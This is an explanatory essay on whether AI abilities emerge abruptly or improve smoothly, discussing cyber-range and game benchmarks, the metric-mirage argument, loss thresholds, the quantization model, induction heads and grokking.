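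On 1 December the UK government's AI Security Institute reported an even sharper contrast in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026). The institute uses simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can carry out an attack without human help. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, represents a company network with stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while the later GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed.

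EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. Luck is unlikely to explain such a record, since even a model with a true success rate of 78% would complete 12 runs in a row only about one time in 20.

However, the conditions favoured the models, because the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards and the simulation had no security team watching. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The results therefore don't show how often it would have broken into the network as designed. The error could also explain some of the contrast between the models, unless GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start.

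Each run either succeeds or fails, so a moderate improvement in skill could also produce the leap. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on challenges at four levels of difficulty. Success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any at the highest level. These gains are large, but they look much more like steep rises than like an ability appearing suddenly.

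An earlier range from the institute, The Last Ones, also gave intermediate results. One version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer checkpoint in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The institute has reported Zero Energy results for only three models, all from OpenAI, so a model from another company might well fall in between.

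The Zero Energy result is better evidence of a break in the trend when capabilities are plotted by release date. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". The institute's staff test frontier models for a living, and they expected the wrong result, although they had not made a numerical forecast.

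The strategy video game Slay the Spire shows more clearly how difficulty affects the apparent size of a jump. The player builds a deck of cards and has to survive a long series of fights. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) describes a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI built from the game. In six months, frontier models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of runs at the base difficulty. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported on 23 October that GPT-6 Astra won 98%.

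At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol 20%, while the other models won almost none. Top human players win an estimated 85%. The same model can therefore seem to have mastered the game or barely begun to win, depending on the setting. This fits a skill that grows over a range of levels and reaches the level needed for easier settings first. Win rates rise steeply when plotted by release date, but without an earlier forecast, we can't tell whether they also broke a trend.

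The models have a lot of information about Slay the Spire, which is nearly a decade old, so Epoch's researchers also tested them on its 2026 sequel. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting. That setting is easier than the original's hardest, so the two win rates are not directly comparable, but the result makes it unlikely that memorised advice about the first game fully explains the models' performance.

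Broader measures changed much less between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The two models tied at 61 in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and Lee put them at 162 and 166 on Epoch's index in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. This is consistent with Ganguli and colleagues' comparison with the weather, since an average can move slowly while a few of its parts move fast. It is also a reason to be cautious about examples picked afterwards, because with hundreds of benchmarks in use, some will probably rise dramatically in any six months, and people will talk about those.

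### Learning from examples in the prompt

Sheng Lu and colleagues raised another objection to the examples from 2022. They suspected that many supposedly separate abilities were really one, in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's team tested models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families without examples in the prompt, and the models performed near randomly on complex tasks. Lu's team concluded that in-context learning was essential to the emergent abilities they studied. Berti and colleagues caution that the study relied on right-or-wrong scoring and may not apply to newer models.

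The 67 emergent BIG-bench tasks may not be 67 separate jumps. If larger models became better at using examples, that alone could have improved their performance on dozens of tasks. The same issue came up with the Lake Turkana molluscs. If a change in the water altered the shells of several lineages at once, those shells are evidence of one event rather than several.

Even if this objection is right, a jump remains. Berti and colleagues report that larger models are better at in-context learning, the ability to learn a new pattern from examples. Lu's result would then mean that there is one very general emergent ability instead of many, and a developer who had tested only small models would still not have known which tasks a larger one could perform.

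In-context learning also can't explain every threshold by itself. GPT-3 began to solve three-digit sums at 13 billion parameters but longer sums only at 175 billion, even though the prompt included solved examples in both cases. Since the 13-billion model could already make some use of such examples, something else must have held it back on longer sums, perhaps an unreliable procedure for carrying.

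The objection applies less to the ARC-AGI-3 results, because the games come with no solved examples or instructions. A model has to find the rules by making moves and watching what happens. This could also count as in-context learning, since the model learns from what it has seen during the game, but it is much more demanding than copying a pattern from solved examples, and the models of March 2026 could barely do it.

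## The case that the metric makes the jump

Sheldon's Welsh trilobites seemed to change abruptly in lists of species names because a name can switch at a single rock layer even when the animals change slowly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, three computer scientists at Stanford, proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many jumps in AI have a similar cause. They argued that models improve smoothly and that the metric makes this improvement look like a jump.

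### From one token to a whole answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Suppose that the loss on each token of the answer follows a scaling law:

loss = (*c* / *N*)ᵃ

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is the size at which the loss equals 1, and *a* is a positive number that sets how fast the loss falls. Since loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, the chance of getting one token right is

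*p* = exp(−loss)

As the model grows, *p* climbs smoothly towards 1. Now suppose the metric is exact match, which gives credit only when the whole answer is right. If the answer has *L* tokens, and each is right or wrong independently of the others, then

exact match ≈ *p*ᴸ

Schaeffer and colleagues compared exact match with token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct the answer. The average edit distance is about *L* × (1 − *p*), which falls linearly as *p* rises. The table applies both metrics to the same five models on a task with ten-token answers.

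| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

From the first model to the second, the number of wrong tokens falls by three and exact match rises by 11 percentage points. From the second to the last, the number of wrong tokens falls by less than two, but exact match rises by almost 80 points. Raising *p* by one percentage point adds about 0.02 points to exact match when *p* is near 0.5 and about nine points when it is near 0.99.

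Answer length also affects the model size at which the score rises. By the formulas above, a model needs *L*^(1/*a*) times as many parameters to reach a given exact-match score on an *L*-token answer as on a one-token answer. If *a* is 0.5, a ten-token answer requires a model 100 times larger. Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, derive the same factor for answers with several fields that must all be right. Longer sums might therefore have required a larger GPT-3 model than three-digit sums did, even if every model had the necessary procedures, such as carrying.

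Exact match produces a steep but continuous rise, because *p*ᴸ is a continuous function of *p*. A multiple-choice question, however, gives full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option and no credit otherwise. A model that assigns 34% to the right option and 36% to a wrong one gets no credit, while a slightly larger model that reverses those two numbers gets full credit.

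The Brier score, a continuous alternative, adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A lower score is better, and in the example the score would barely change.

However, a benchmark averages over many questions, which would normally switch from wrong to right at different model sizes. The average jumps only if many of them switch at about the same size, and the scoring rule alone doesn't explain why they would.

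### Three tests

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument on four of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy stayed near zero and then rose sharply. When the researchers scored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved smoothly.

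They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model's exact-match accuracy was better than chance. Accuracy also fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit in the answer, as *p*ᴸ implies. These results are good evidence that GPT-3's arithmetic had been improving before the visible rise. But the largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest, so the test reveals little about what happens between those sizes.

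The second test used the published BIG-bench results. The researchers reasoned that if abilities really appeared suddenly, they should do so under any reasonable metric. They calculated a score essentially the same as breakthroughness and found possible emergence under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Jason Wei's separate, hand-compiled list of emergent abilities included only four metrics, and two of them, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

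The 92% figure doesn't account for how often BIG-bench used those two metrics, so it is less informative than it looks. If those metrics had also produced 92% of all results, including the smooth ones, the figure would be no evidence against emergence. Changing the metric on a fixed set of outputs is a better test. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for Google's LaMDA models, on tasks where multiple-choice grade showed a jump, and the jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score instead.

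In the third test, the researchers tried to create jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then measured the share of images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, and for some cut-offs this share rose abruptly. Networks that recognise handwritten characters produced similar curves when the researchers gave credit only for classifying every character in a set correctly.

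These experiments show that a metric can create an apparent jump by itself, but not that it did so in any particular language model. The paper concludes that some earlier claims of emergence appear to be mirages, but states that it has not ruled out emergent abilities in language models. Schaeffer was less cautious in an interview with Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

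### Choosing a metric for the task

In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak compares exact match to a one-metre hurdle. An athlete's jump gets steadily higher with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Someone who needs to get over the hurdle cares about the chance of clearing it. Barak argues that many real tasks are like this, especially those that involve reasoning, because they take several steps and one mistake can ruin the rest.

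The right metric depends on what someone can do with a partly correct answer. A translation with one wrong word in ten may still be useful, but a bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number is not. A programmer can often repair a single bad line in minutes, so partial credit makes sense for a coding assistant, but the same program may be worthless if it has to run unattended. A pass-or-fail score is reasonable for testing whether an AI can complete a cyberattack alone, but a skilled attacker could benefit from a model that completes only half the steps.

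Edit distance also counts an error in the units digit of a sum the same as an error in the thousands digit. A model that learned only the usual length and first digit of the answers would improve its score without learning to add. The smooth curve for GPT-3 might therefore reflect both growing skill at addition and better guesses about what an answer looks like.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and they knew of no research on whether people's judgements have thresholds. Slides from Stanford's ReFORM Reading Group (2026), also titled *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, raise a related doubt that many of the capabilities people care about may not be smooth functions of the probability of each token.

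If users need the whole answer, a steep rise in exact-match scores is a real change in what the model is good for. But Schaeffer's argument shows that such a rise doesn't require a sudden change inside the model.

### Smooth curves found afterwards

Wei replied to critics in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. The first reason it gives for caring about these abilities is that they are hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models. A smooth metric solves this problem only if a forecaster could have chosen it in advance and converted its values into the score that matters.

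The translation works well for GPT-3's three-digit addition. Under the formulas above, the negative logarithm of exact match equals *L* times the loss, so it should fall as a power of model size. Accuracy was 1% at 6.7 billion parameters and 8% at 13 billion, which gives values of 4.61 and 2.53. Extending the same power law to 175 billion parameters gives 0.24, or an accuracy of 79%, compared with the actual 80%.

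Such close agreement is partly luck. The 1% is rounded, and a true value of 0.6% or 1.4% would have led to a prediction of 85% or 72%, respectively. But a forecaster using any of the three values would have predicted a large improvement, so this jump is compatible with a single smooth curve.

The calculation relies on hindsight, because we already know which formula fits. It also requires two models that get some sums right. The fit implies that the loss on these answers fell to about an eighth of its previous value with each tenfold increase in model size. Average loss on text falls far more slowly, so a forecaster could not have worked out this rate from the ordinary scaling law.

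Addition is also unusually easy to divide into parts. Barak points out that we may not know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable ones until someone has solved it.

### When tokens do not fail independently

Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, but they keep it as an approximation because it reproduces the shape of the published curves.

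The exact probability that a whole answer is right is the chance that the first token is right, times the chance that the second is right given the first, and so on. Replacing these chances with a single average *p* can make the estimate very inaccurate. If a model gets every token right on half the questions and every token wrong on the other half, its average *p* is 0.5, and the formula predicts an exact match of 0.1% on ten-token answers. The real figure is 50%. Per-token accuracy and exact match are always equal for such a model, so switching between them could not remove a jump.

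Errors may also be concentrated in a few tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes separate error rates for these key tokens and for the rest. Suppose a 100-token answer has five key tokens, each with a 10% chance of error, and each of the others has a 0.01% chance. The answer is right about 58% of the time. If it doubles in length without gaining any key tokens, it is still right about 58% of the time, whereas a uniform error rate would reduce that to 34%. The effective exponent in this case is closer to five than to the full length of the answer.

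The same paper observes that language models routinely correct themselves in the middle of an answer. This matters especially for models that reason at length before answering. Many chains of reasoning can lead to the same correct result, so multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in one chain greatly understates the chance of success.

Early mistakes can also cause later ones, because the model continues from text that contains them. The later mistakes can increase edit distance, but they don't lower exact match, because the first mistake already reduces that score to zero. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that accumulated errors in generated text grew with the square of its length rather than in proportion to it. Edit distance, the supposedly linear metric, can therefore be nonlinear too. When an answer can contain some errors and still be acceptable, *Limits of Reliability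 and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that early errors leave room for fewer later ones, which makes an acceptable answer less likely.

None of this rules out Schaeffer's explanation for GPT-3's arithmetic, where exact-match accuracy fell with answer length roughly in line with the formula. But the same pattern doesn't necessarily hold for programs, proofs or long tasks.

### Tipping points in the loss

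The best-known experimental challenge to the metric argument is *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du, Zeng and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They plotted performance against a model's training loss instead of its size. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters.

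The team tested models on 12 tasks. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the tasks, including reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, a set of mathematical word problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

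Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous metrics. The probability the models gave the right option also stayed at chance until the loss fell below the threshold, then rose. The Brier score began to improve earlier, which at first seems to support Schaeffer.

However, a Brier score can improve without any gain in knowledge. On four-option questions where each option is correct equally often, a model that is always certain the answer is A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, although it knows no more about the questions. Du and colleagues therefore counted only scores below 0.75 as real progress, and their models reached such scores only after passing the threshold.

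Du and colleagues raised the same objection to Schaeffer's LaMDA test. If Schaeffer's team divided each Brier score by the number of options, as they inferred from the plotted values, then only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. The smaller models' smooth improvement might then have come from becoming less confident in wrong answers. This seriously weakens the LaMDA test, though it doesn't affect the GPT-3 arithmetic results.

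Mengzhou Xia and colleagues had earlier found that models gave steadily higher probability to the correct answers on BIG-bench. Du's team noted that the wrong answers had also become more probable and that the two diverged only near the end of training, so the earlier rise didn't mean the models had learned to choose between them.

Du's result is evidence for a trend break but not for a discontinuity, because performance is flat above a loss of 2.2 and improves gradually below it. Du's team used continuous metrics only for the two multiple-choice exams. They scored the word problems by exact match, so the *p*ᴸ effect could explain why the word-problem curves stayed flat for so long.

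The format of the questions may also explain the exam results. In a multiple-choice test, a tester can have the model name a letter or can compare the probabilities it assigns to the full text of each option. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, notes that choosing a letter is not a natural task for a model trained only to predict text. *Arabic Stable LM* (2024) compared the two formats during training and judged the full-text version a more reliable measure of progress. Du's models might therefore have known some of the answers before they learned to connect them with letters.

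But Du and colleagues report that scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the start. They thought scores on the exams were flat because the exams were harder. Scoring the same checkpoints on MMLU in both formats would help separate the two explanations.

A loss of 2.2 can mean different things for different models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. The team found that loss also predicted performance in two other model families, LLaMA and Pythia, but lacked the data to check either for a threshold.

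### Averages, training runs and current models

A flat stretch can also come from averaging different kinds of questions. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions first fell and then rose, while performance on easy ones rose, dipped and then improved steadily. These invented scores show how the two can cancel out:

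| Questions | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 50% | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| Hard | 30% | 20% | 25% | 35% | 50% |
| Average | 35% | 35% | 35% | 47.5% | 62.5% |

The average shows no change before size 4, although both groups have been changing all along. This plateau comes from the mixture of questions, so changing the metric might not remove it.

Other researchers have found abrupt changes in continuous measures during training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several measures of a model's language, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, concludes that metrics explain some but not all reported cases of emergence. It cites sharp changes in the loss on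 individual examples and in models' internal representations. Much of this evidence comes from single training runs, so it can't show that abilities would also jump across finished models of increasing size.

There is also new evidence for the metric effect in current models. Alpay and Alakkad asked a group of language models for answers with several fields that a program could check. Exact match stayed near zero until one model succeeded, while a score with partial credit rose smoothly across the group. According to their analysis, a checker that tells a model the direction of its error without revealing the answer can remove a threshold that comes from the metric, but it can't help a model that is unable to do the arithmetic.

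In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) objects that arguments about metrics and loss miss the real nature of emergence, which is that a network has abilities one can't derive from its individual neurons. That may be true, but those abilities could still develop gradually.

The monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the model series, the questions and the metric as part of an ability's definition. On this view, the claim "the model learned arithmetic at 13 billion parameters" is incomplete without the sums and the scoring rule. The book recommends checking whether a jump survives a continuous score, separate results for easy and hard questions, and different prompts. It also allows that both explanations can be right, since a model may learn several component skills gradually and then combine them in a new way.

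A jump in a pass-or-fail score doesn't prove that the model itself changed abruptly, because, as Schaeffer argues, smooth improvement can produce the same jump. His argument doesn't show that the improvement was smooth in every case, or that anyone could have predicted when a model would become useful. Jumps that persist under continuous metrics, as those in Du's exam results do, must be explained by the questions or by how the models learn.

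## The case that many small jumps add up to a smooth curve

A model could learn each skill abruptly and still improve smoothly overall, as long as it learned different skills at different times. On this third view, the smooth loss curve and the sudden abilities are both real.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a formula. They used "quanta" to mean indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, which a network either has or lacks. A quantum might be a fact or a procedure such as continuing a numbered list.

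### Skills in order of usefulness

The quantization model makes three assumptions. A network's performance depends only on which skills it has learned. Some skills help with more of the text than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. Usefulness also falls as a power of rank, so the skill ranked *k* helps to predict this share of the text:

*p*ₖ = *k*^−(α+1) / *Z*

Here α is a positive number, and *Z* is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. If α is 1, the second skill is a quarter as useful as the first and the tenth is a hundredth as useful.

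Suppose each piece of text calls for exactly one skill. The loss on that piece is *b* before the network learns the skill and *a* afterwards. A network with the *n* most useful skills then has an average loss of

*L*(*n*) = *a* + (*b* − *a*) × (*p*ₙ₊₁ + *p*ₙ₊₂ + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of text that needs a skill the network still lacks. For large *n*, an integral approximates this sum as *n*^−α / (α*Z*), so the loss above *a* falls as a power of the number of skills. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network with ten times the parameters has room for ten times the skills, and loss follows a scaling law in the number of parameters with exponent α.

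The table shows the result when α is 1, *b* is 5 and *a* is 1.

| Skills learned | Text that needs an unlearned skill | Average loss | Fall in average loss from one more skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 2.57 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 5.8% | 1.23 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.60% | 1.024 | 0.00024 |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 1.0024 | 0.0000024 |

From the second row on, learning ten times as many skills cuts the part of the loss above 1 by a factor of almost ten. Learning the 101st skill lowers the average loss by only 0.00024, too little to notice on a chart. But on text that needs this skill, the loss falls from 5 to 1, which raises the probability of the right word from 0.7% to 37%, so a benchmark made of such text would show a jump.

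Real language models improve much more slowly than this. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for Pythia, a family of open models. At that rate, a tenfold increase in parameters removes about 17% of the loss above the minimum, and halving that loss takes roughly 4,200 times as many parameters. In the quantization model, such a low exponent means that rare skills account for much of the remaining loss.

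The amount of training data can also limit how many skills a network learns. If each skill takes a fixed number of examples to learn, the network learns only those that occur often enough in its data. The number of skills then grows as the data to the power 1/(α+1), and the loss falls with exponent α/(α+1). When α is 1, learning ten times as many skills takes 100 times as much data.

The same reasoning gives the same exponent for training steps. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size accurately but usually underestimates the effect of longer training. The paper proposes a "Domino model", in which a network learns skills one after another and the two exponents are equal. Both models assume separate skills, but they differ on when a network learns them.

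### An artificial task and real text

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial task made of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network receives a string of 100 ones and zeros and determines whether the number of ones at three particular positions is odd or even. The three positions differ between subtasks, and extra digits identify the subtask. The researchers made some subtasks much more common than others, following a power law with α equal to 0.4.

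The average loss fell as a power law with network size, data and training steps. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, and the networks tended to master common subtasks before rare ones. Many sudden improvements can therefore add up to a smooth scaling law.

However, the researchers designed the task to have the structure the theory assumes. This design also partly explains the abruptness, because someone who looks at only two of the three positions can do no better than guess. Language may not have such a neatly divided structure.

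In a test on real text, researchers recorded the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. The models ranged from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes, though on some it fell at one particular size.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that tokens which models learn to predict abruptly depend on one skill, and tokens they learn to predict gradually depend on several. They call these tokens monogenic and polygenic, after traits that depend on one gene or many. But the theory could explain any smooth curve by assuming enough hidden skills. Eldredge and Gould made a similar complaint about gradualists, who could dismiss any jump in the fossil record as a gap in the rock.

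The researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they acknowledge that treating learning as smooth might be simpler. They also did only one training run at each model size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

They looked for the skills themselves in the smallest Pythia model. For each of 10,000 tokens that the model predicted well, they calculated which changes to its parameters would most affect the prediction, then grouped the tokens for which those changes were similar. Many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.

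The theory predicts that the size of these groups falls as a power of their rank, with an exponent of 1.08. The researchers measured about 1.24 and put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so their result is consistent with the theory but also with many other exponents.

### Induction heads

Researchers can track a capability much more closely by saving hundreds of checkpoints from a single training run than by comparing a handful of model sizes. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic used this approach to study how language models learn to use earlier text (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022).

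An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in a text, the induction head raises the probability of "Dursley" when "Mrs" appears again.

An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer, which attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The induction head finds a token whose record matches the current token, then copies the token it found into the prediction. Since the two heads have to be in different layers, an ordinary one-layer model can't do this.

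The team measured in-context learning by subtracting the loss on the 500th token of a text from the loss on the 50th. A model that uses context well predicts later tokens better, which makes the difference larger. In models with more than one layer, the difference stayed below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens into training. By 5 billion tokens it had risen to roughly 0.4, and it stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

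Induction heads formed during the same period, and the overall loss curve had a small bump. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

In small models built only from attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning by this measure. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a one-layer model could form induction heads, it acquired in-context learning too. This is strong evidence of a causal connection in small models. For the largest models, the researchers had only correlational evidence, and 15 checkpoints per model were too few to show how abrupt the change was.

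The loss is a continuous metric, so the choice of metric can't explain this jump. But the change took 2.5 billion tokens of training, so it was a steep rise rather than a discontinuity. Models of very different sizes also went through it at about the same stage of training and reached about the same score. Induction heads show that a model can acquire a general skill quickly during training, but they don't explain why GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers at 175 billion parameters and mostly failed at 13 billion.

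### Grokking and the progress beneath it

Some networks memorise their training examples and, much later, suddenly start to get new examples right, which researchers call grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a network that did this to see what had changed inside it.

Their one-layer transformer learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 plus 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right, but it did badly on unseen pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data. Its accuracy on them then rose to nearly 100%.

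The finished network had learned to add by rotation. It represented each number *a* as an angle, 2π*ka*/113, and used trigonometric identities to combine the angles of the two numbers. To choose an answer *c*, it in effect calculated

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

which equals 1 when *c* is the right answer and is smaller otherwise. The network used five values of *k* and added up the five waves, which made the right answer stand out from near misses. When the researchers removed any one of these five frequencies from the output, the loss rose significantly. When they removed everything else, the network did slightly better.

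They then went back to the earlier checkpoints. One measure kept only the five frequencies and recorded how well the network could do with them alone. Another removed those frequencies and recorded how much worse the network did on its training pairs. Together these measures divide the run into three phases:

| Passes through the data | Inside the network | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training pairs | High |
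| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation method develops alongside the memorised answers | Still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade | Falls suddenly |

The networks showed grokking only when training included weight decay or a similar pressure. Weight decay keeps pushing parameters towards zero, so it gradually favours the rotation method, which needs smaller parameters than memorising does. The sudden improvement came when the network lost its memorised answers, after it had already built the general method.

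The internal change was therefore gradual, even though the loss on unseen pairs fell abruptly. This fits poorly with the quantization model's assumption that a network either has a skill or lacks it. For about 8,000 passes, this network had a partial skill, which barely affected its answers to new questions. The researchers could construct the smooth measures only after studying the finished network to learn which five frequencies to look for.

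*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes such frequencies in a simpler two-layer network to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which features that happen to start with an advantage outgrow the others.

Language models usually train on most of their text only once, so a network trained on the same pairs thousands of times may be a poor guide to them. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) instead trains models on each example only once. The models gradually learn internal features that have little visible effect, then suddenly master the whole task. Memorisation doesn't explain the delay, because at first they do badly on old examples as well as new ones. Barak's post *Emergent abilities and grokking* describes a similar result for odd-or-even problems like those in Michaud's test. The error dropped abruptly, but the network had been putting more and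 more weight on the right digits beforehand.

### Splitting the loss

Researchers already knew to look for induction heads and grokking. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tried to find sudden changes without choosing a skill in advance. They suspected that such changes are common and that the average loss hides most of them.

They first separated the loss by example, but one example may call for several skills that the model learns at different times. They therefore also separated it by the direction in which the parameters moved. Each training update changes millions of parameters at once, and one can divide this movement into parts, as one can divide a walk north-east into a northward part and an eastward part. The contribution of one direction to the change in loss on an example is roughly

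slope of the loss in that direction × distance moved in that direction

with a correction for curvature. The researchers chose directions in which the loss curved most sharply, calculated these contributions throughout training, and grouped examples whose loss changed at similar times.

They tested the method on a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers, measuring its loss on 5,000 digits of the answers every 20 training steps. Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them by position, such as units and tens, but didn't isolate the digits that required a carry, which made up at most 51% of any group. When the researchers also separated the loss by direction, 97% of the digits in one group required a carry.

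The average loss levelled off after about 1,000 steps. Kangaslahti and colleagues report that 35.5% of the groups found by their method had a breakthrough after that point, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves. But they date a breakthrough to the point where a curve's rate of change increases most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. The percentage is therefore better evidence of when the changes happened than of how abrupt they were. Their plots are stronger evidence of abruptness, and some show sharp drops.

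They also trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, where the groups corresponded to grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some groups also changed suddenly in one direction while the ordinary loss on the same words stayed smooth.

That last detail limits what we can conclude about abilities from the result. A sharp change in one direction is only part of the change in the model's performance, and other directions can smooth it out even for a single group of words. Someone using the model sees only the combined effect, so they might notice no jump in its ability to carry digits in arithmetic, even when the method finds one beneath the smooth curve.

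A skill can also change sharply in the model's output without a visible change in the average loss. For example, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports abrupt changes in vocabulary and word length that didn't show up in the model's loss curve.

### The luck of the random seed

All these studies track models during training, but the original dispute was about model size. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they can't tell an effect of size from luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models at each size, varying only the random seed.

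For one task, the researchers trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, depending on whether the models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers. On a similar counting task, with the same data and training settings, the chart of accuracy against size had a dramatic jump for one random seed and was almost a straight line for another.

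In the addition experiment, the most common score jumped at a certain model size. The average score and the share of runs scoring above 20% rose more gradually. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the chance of success can change smoothly even though each model either has the skill or doesn't.

Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five model sizes. If many developers each train one model per size, about 57% of them will see a switch from failure to success with no reversals. Some will see the switch between the first two sizes, and others between the last two. Each of their charts will show a jump, even though the chance of success rises in a straight line.

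The researchers also found a real threshold. Successful runs appeared abruptly when they increased the number of layers from two to three, or the number of attention heads in each layer to two. One-layer models failed on the longer numbers regardless of width. The number of layers must be a whole number, so there are no models between two and three layers to test.

Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity for the skill. Most runs began to succeed only at larger sizes, so a chart with one model per size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

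The two clusters remained when the researchers rescored the models by the highest loss on any digit of the answer, which is a continuous measure, so exact-match scoring did not cause them.

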